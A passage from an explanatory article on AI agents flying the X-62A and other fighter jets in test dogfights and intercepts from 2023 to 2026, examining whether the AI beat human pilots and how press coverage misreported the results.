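or about one flight in eight. Each flight contained several fights, so the rate per fight could be lower, but nothing here comes close to measuring the risk of an event as rare as a mid-air collision. The officials' statements also leave open whether an automatic safety trip ever intervened. A pilot who never touches the switch may have had a well-behaved agent, or a good set of trips.

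### What the agents didn't have to do

The 2023 flights tested whether an agent could dogfight safely and within the rules. They left out several things a fighter must do in combat, most importantly finding the enemy.

A human pilot tracks an opponent by eye and with sensors, often while looking backwards under heavy g. The agent didn't have to. According to Search, an Air Force test pilot, the F-16 supplied everything the agent needed to know about it. That data might be fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors could produce megabits every second for the aircraft to interpret. According to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, the Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data the whole time.

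This made the test safer and was a reasonable choice for a first attempt, but it also removed much of the difficulty, because the agent could not lose sight of the F-16. A real enemy would not transmit its position, so the agent would have to rely on sensors, which are far less reliable. Search notes that radar warning receivers raise false alarms and that infrared sensors can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. An aircraft that loses GPS may also drift from its estimated position by 0.8 nautical miles per hour or more. At that rate, it would be about 800 feet off after ten minutes, which is more than the minimum distance between two jets in a practice fight.

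The agents also fought without live weapons, as pilots do in training. They fought only one against one, although ACE's original plan included larger fights. AACO's agents had flown the X-62A beyond visual range in December 2022, but only against a simulated opponent.

### Later tests

DARPA continued the dogfight tests in 2024, and the X-62A has since flown in several other projects. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested safety software that kept the jet within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, over five flights.

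A project called Have Remy worked on missile evasion in late 2025. According to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the X-62A received a warning of an incoming surface-to-air missile and the AI flew the evasive manoeuvre without the pilot's help. The article says the AI "detected the missile", but the warning was simulated, so the test covered the AI's response, not its ability to detect a missile.

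Test Pilot School students defined the scenario and helped shape the training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. The flights were the first in which one of the company's AI systems directly controlled the X-62A. The company says that the agents' behaviour carried over well from simulation, and that its engineers could recreate in the simulator what they saw in flight. It gives no figures for how closely flight and simulation matched, or for how often the manoeuvre would have defeated the missile. The Aviationist found it unclear how the flights and the rounds of training fitted together.

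The HAVE HEAT project took up the sensor problem in April 2026. The X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat, and an agent used the pod's data to steer the jet towards a real T-38 trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force and the company did not announce them until August, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

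These flights closed part of the gap that Search had described, since the agent was now acting on its own aircraft's measurements of a live target. But an intercept ends when the jet reaches a good position, which is roughly where a dogfight begins. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape, how many intercepts the agent attempted, or how it performed when the pod lost its target. An opponent that turned hard and kept leaving the sensor's view would be a much harder test.

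A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested another company's agent and stricter safety rules, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar.

There is still only one X-62A, which limits testing and rules out fights between teams of AI-flown jets. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore been converting six ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

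The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which aims at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. AIR's agents have to work from incomplete and uncertain information, which the 2023 agents never faced. According to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, published in August 2026, the flights were expected to expand from one aircraft to several over the following 12 to 24 months. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range by September 2026.

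## Did the AI beat the human pilot?

DARPA and the Air Force withheld the score when they announced the September 2023 dogfights, and they do not appear to have released it since. The April 2026 version of DARPA's page on the flights gives no result. Officials and reporters have made several remarks about AI beating pilots, but none clearly refers to those two weeks of flights.

### The announcement and the refusal

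On 17 April 2024, DARPA announced the dogfight in a short statement and a video, and the Air Force published a press release by Kohler. None of these included the result. When DefenseScoop published its story, the Defense Department had not told it whether the AI had won.

On the Friday, Hefron and Valpiani told reporters that the agents had performed well but refused to give a win–loss ratio for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. In the longer answer that Defense One printed, Hefron said that the team had many objectives and that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. The purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely.

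Those two reasons seem to conflict, because a rival air force would learn little from a ratio that reveals little about the agents. They could both hold if the ratio means little alone but is useful to an analyst who also knows the starting positions, the weapons and the version of the agent in each fight. Officials who released the ratio would then have faced questions about those details.

Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* left open whether the team kept score. It probably did, because there would be little reason to cite national security if there were no score to withhold.

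The lack of a published score is weak evidence of who won, because a military might hide either a win or a loss to conceal how good or bad its software is. DARPA did publish the AI's 5–0 win in 2020, which might suggest that it would have published another. But the 2020 contest was a public tournament in a simulator, while the 2023 work fed into combat drones that the Air Force planned to buy.

"Performed well" doesn't settle the matter either. An agent that starts on the defensive can fly well and still lose.

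### Would a score have meant anything?

Hefron had a point about a single overall score. The agents flew from defensive, offensive and neutral set-ups, and the overall win rate depends heavily on how many fights began from each. If $f_s$ is the share of fights that began from set-up $s$, and $w_s$ is the agent's win rate from there, the overall rate is

$$W=\sum_s f_s\,w_s$$

Take an invented agent that wins 90 percent of its offensive fights, 50 percent of its neutral ones and 10 percent of its defensive ones. In a campaign with 60 percent defensive starts and 20 percent of each other kind, it wins

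$$0.6\times0.1+0.2\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=0.34$$

or 34 percent of its fights. If the offensive and defensive shares change places, the same agent wins 66 percent against the same pilot. A headline writer could call the first campaign a defeat and the second a victory, although the agent flew equally well in both.

The crew also switched between agents, and engineers changed the software nearly every day. An overall score would combine results from good and bad versions, perhaps including early failures that engineers later fixed.

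A score could still be informative. The team could have published a separate tally for each set-up, ideally alongside the results of human pilots who flew the X-62A from the same positions. If, for example, human pilots got a kill in 80 percent of their offensive fights and an agent did so in 60 percent, readers would learn that the agent did worse than the humans even though it won most of those fights. Shield AI set its agents separate targets for offensive and defensive fights in simulation, so at least one developer thought such figures were useful.

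In Kohler's release, Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, argued more broadly that anyone who saw the X-62A as a jet that could dogfight by itself "misses the point", because the dogfight was a problem to solve so that the school could start testing AI in the air. That is a fair account of the programme's aims, but the result of a fight is of interest even when winning isn't the main aim. DARPA's video included the AI's five wins in the 2020 simulator contest, Defense News (2024) reported, so DARPA seems to have thought that contest's result was of interest.

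### What officials and reporters said about winning

Besides the April briefing, there are three statements about how the AI did against human pilots. Kendall made two of them, one at a defence forum in December 2023 and the other at a May 2024 conference that DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) covered. The third is a sentence in Associated Press' *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, a report on Kendall's flight in the X-62A.

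| Date | Speaker | Event | What was said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Frank Kendall | Unclear; DARPA work on "manned versus unmanned combat" | "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test" |
| 19 April 2024 | Ryan Hefron and James Valpiani | The September 2023 dogfights | The agents performed well; win–loss ratio withheld |
| May 2024 | Associated Press, naming no source for the sentence | Unclear; versions under test on the X-62A | Some versions were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat" |
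| 8 May 2024 | Frank Kendall | The flight of 2 May 2024 | "It was roughly an even fight" |

Kendall's December remark is the strongest of these, but it is also the hardest to match to particular fights. He may have meant the September 2023 dogfights, since he spoke about two months after them and had "just" received a briefing from DARPA. But "routinely" fits a long run of simulated fights better than two weeks of flying, and "unmanned" is an odd description of the X-62A, which had two pilots aboard. The remark therefore can't establish the result of the September dogfights.

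Kendall also added a condition, saying that the AI won "with the way they structured the test". He may have meant that the set-up favoured the AI, or only that a different set-up could have produced a different result. When Breaking Defense quoted him in a look back at 2023, it dropped those words and inserted "because" in brackets, which made it appear that the AI won simply because it reacts faster.

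Kendall attributed the outcome mostly to speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI "a microsecond". The agents with published figures are much slower than that. In 2020, Lockheed Martin's agent received new data every 0.02 seconds (20,000 microseconds), and Falco changed its commands about every 0.1 seconds. A pilot who needs 0.3 seconds to act takes about 15 times as long as the first interval and 3 times as long as the second. By Kendall's figures, the same pilot would take 300,000 times as long as the AI. Newer agents may decide faster, but the jet still needs time to respond.

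AP's sentence is more specific about the software, since it concerns versions under test on the X-62A, but AP didn't specify where or when they beat anyone. The wins could have come in the air, in September 2023 or in 2024, or in a simulator. The reporter interviewed Kendall and quoted the base's test pilots, so the claim may well have come from someone who knew. Still, it shows only that some versions had won some fights by May 2024. AP also reported only about two dozen similar flights since September, so any winning record in the air was short.

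### Kendall's flight

Only the "even fight" remark came from a named official and described a particular flight. On 2 May 2024, Kendall spent about an hour in the front seat of the X-62A while it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16. He started the automation with a button on the stick, and he described "10 or a dozen" situations and three versions of the AI. The AI tried to get into position to use a short-range missile or the gun, though neither side fired live weapons.

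AP, which was allowed to watch along with NBC, reported that the X-62A exceeded 550 miles per hour and pulled 5 g. The two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, compared with the 2,000 feet that officials gave as the closest distance for September 2023.

Kendall said the opposing pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience and was "very good". In Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, Kendall also recalled the AI chasing the F-16 in a circle, each trying to out-fly the other. The X-62A is a converted F-16, so neither side's aircraft gave it much of an advantage. If both fly close to the limit in such a chase, neither gains much, so an even fight there would mean that the AI could fly about as efficiently as an experienced pilot.

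But "even" was a passenger's impression, and Kendall gave no tally. In the Air Force's account, Hatch and Kozaitis describe a series of test points that were "parts of an aerial dogfight", and a fight that stops partway may have no winner. If there had been 12 complete fights and each side had won six, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true win rate would still run from 21 to 79 percent. Three versions shared the flight, so each would have had only about four fights.

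Kendall was not a neutral judge either. He strongly supported military AI, and his service planned to spend billions of dollars on autonomous drones. Because he had reason to favor the AI, his description of the fight as "roughly even" is more believable than a claim that the AI won would have been. He also said the automation would have done better against a less experienced pilot. That is plausible, but it was a prediction, since the AI faced only one pilot that day.

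### How the press reported the result

Many outlets reported that the result was secret. Defense One wrote, "Who came out on top? Officials wouldn't say." Niles wrote in the first sentence of *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, on the aviation site AVweb, that the Air Force "won't say who won". Kaye, in *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*, put the refusal in the headline. Gizmodo called the outcome the "big unanswered question", and The Verge, in a passage that Big Medium quoted, also reported that DARPA hadn't named a winner.

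Other headlines were ambiguous. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* sounds like an AI win, but the article says the official release did not disclose which side won. *US Air Force confirms AI jet vs human pilot dogfight a success* (2024), on the Philippine site Inquirer.net, suggested an AI win more strongly in its text. It opened with a film in which humans defeat a rogue AI jet and added that "in real life, the outcome seems to be different", but reported only that the AI jet "was able to keep up".

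Outright claims of victory are harder to find. Judging by its web address, TweakReviews seems to have claimed in its headline that the AI won, although the article reports that the team won't reveal the winner. The text closely follows Freethink's article, which had a neutral headline.

The other example concerns Kendall's 2024 flight. The South China Morning Post ran the Associated Press story under a new headline, in which the jet "comes up trumps in dogfight with human pilot". To come up trumps can mean just to do well, but most readers will take it as a win in a headline about a fight. The story's opening describes the flight but doesn't report a win. PBS and Fortune (2024) published the same story under headlines that claimed no victory.

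Two examples, one from a small website, don't show that headlines declaring victory were common. The mistaken belief probably comes more from ambiguous wording and confusion between events.

### How a test turned into a win

The word "successful" caused some of the confusion about who won. A flight test succeeds when it meets its aims, and the chief aim in September 2023 was to show that AI could dogfight safely, so the Air Force could have called the test a success even if the AI agents had lost every fight. GZERO Media reported that the military had called the test a success but hadn't specified who "won".

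Some accounts of the real flights also repeated the 5–0 score from 2020. Freethink displayed the line about the AI's 5–0 win as a pull quote, above the paragraph that explains the simulator contest. TweakReviews' version made it an ordinary sentence, after introducing the real dogfight and before mentioning a simulator. A reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that an AI had beaten a human 5–0 in real jets. Defense News made a smaller mistake when it wrote that the AI had gone five for five against "human pilots", since all five fights were against one pilot, Banger.

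The dates also caused confusion. Kohler's release placed the achievement in 2023 but gave no month for the dogfights, as The Aviationist's *AF Secretary Kendall Flies In AI-Controlled X-62 VISTA at Edwards AFB* (2024) noted. Kendall then flew in a second, well-publicised dogfight about two weeks after the first was announced. In *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?*, in Smithsonian magazine, Strauss (2024) wrote that the first dogfight took place "this past spring" and that the test flights began in September and culminated in mid-April. In fact, the test flights began in December 2022 and reached the dogfights in September 2023, and DARPA announced the dogfights in mid-April.

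SlashGear's 2025 article *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* combines nearly all of these errors. It dates the dogfights first to April 2024 and later to September 2023. It credits the X-62A's agent with the perfect simulator record, and it attributes to the Air Force the claim that the AI was about even with its human opponent in the 21 flights. That claim appears to be Kendall's assessment of a flight more than seven months after those tests. SlashGear and Kaye also report that the jets flew faster than sound, probably another misreading of the 1,200 mph figure.

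Sandboxx News exaggerated more vaguely with the headline *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill to career pilots*. Kendall had compared the AI with one pilot on one flight, but the headline applied this to career pilots in general.

### The Gripen flights of 2025

A later European test also left open whether the AI beat the human pilot. The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing let Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, fly a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. On the third flight, on 3 June 2025, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. Saab (2025) describes scenarios with different starting distances and speeds, some with data from the command-and-control system switched off. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire.

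Neither company's announcement includes a score. Helsing (2025) says Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling an aircraft on complex missions, but gives no flight results to support this. Reuters (2025) called the trial inconclusive on whether the human or the AI performed better.

In The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, who had flown with Centaur as a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would win. He said some pilots would still have a chance, "but that will change fast". Wandt also had a commercial reason to praise Centaur, because Saab sells the Gripen and held 5 percent of Helsing, which makes Centaur, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

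That article applied Wandt's remark to "a dogfight", but all of these engagements took place beyond visual range, so a published score would be little evidence about close-range fighting. It would also be hard to interpret, because whether a simulated missile hits depends on the testers' assumptions about it. The Gripen E is also a newer model than the D, so a win for Centaur could have come partly from the better aircraft.
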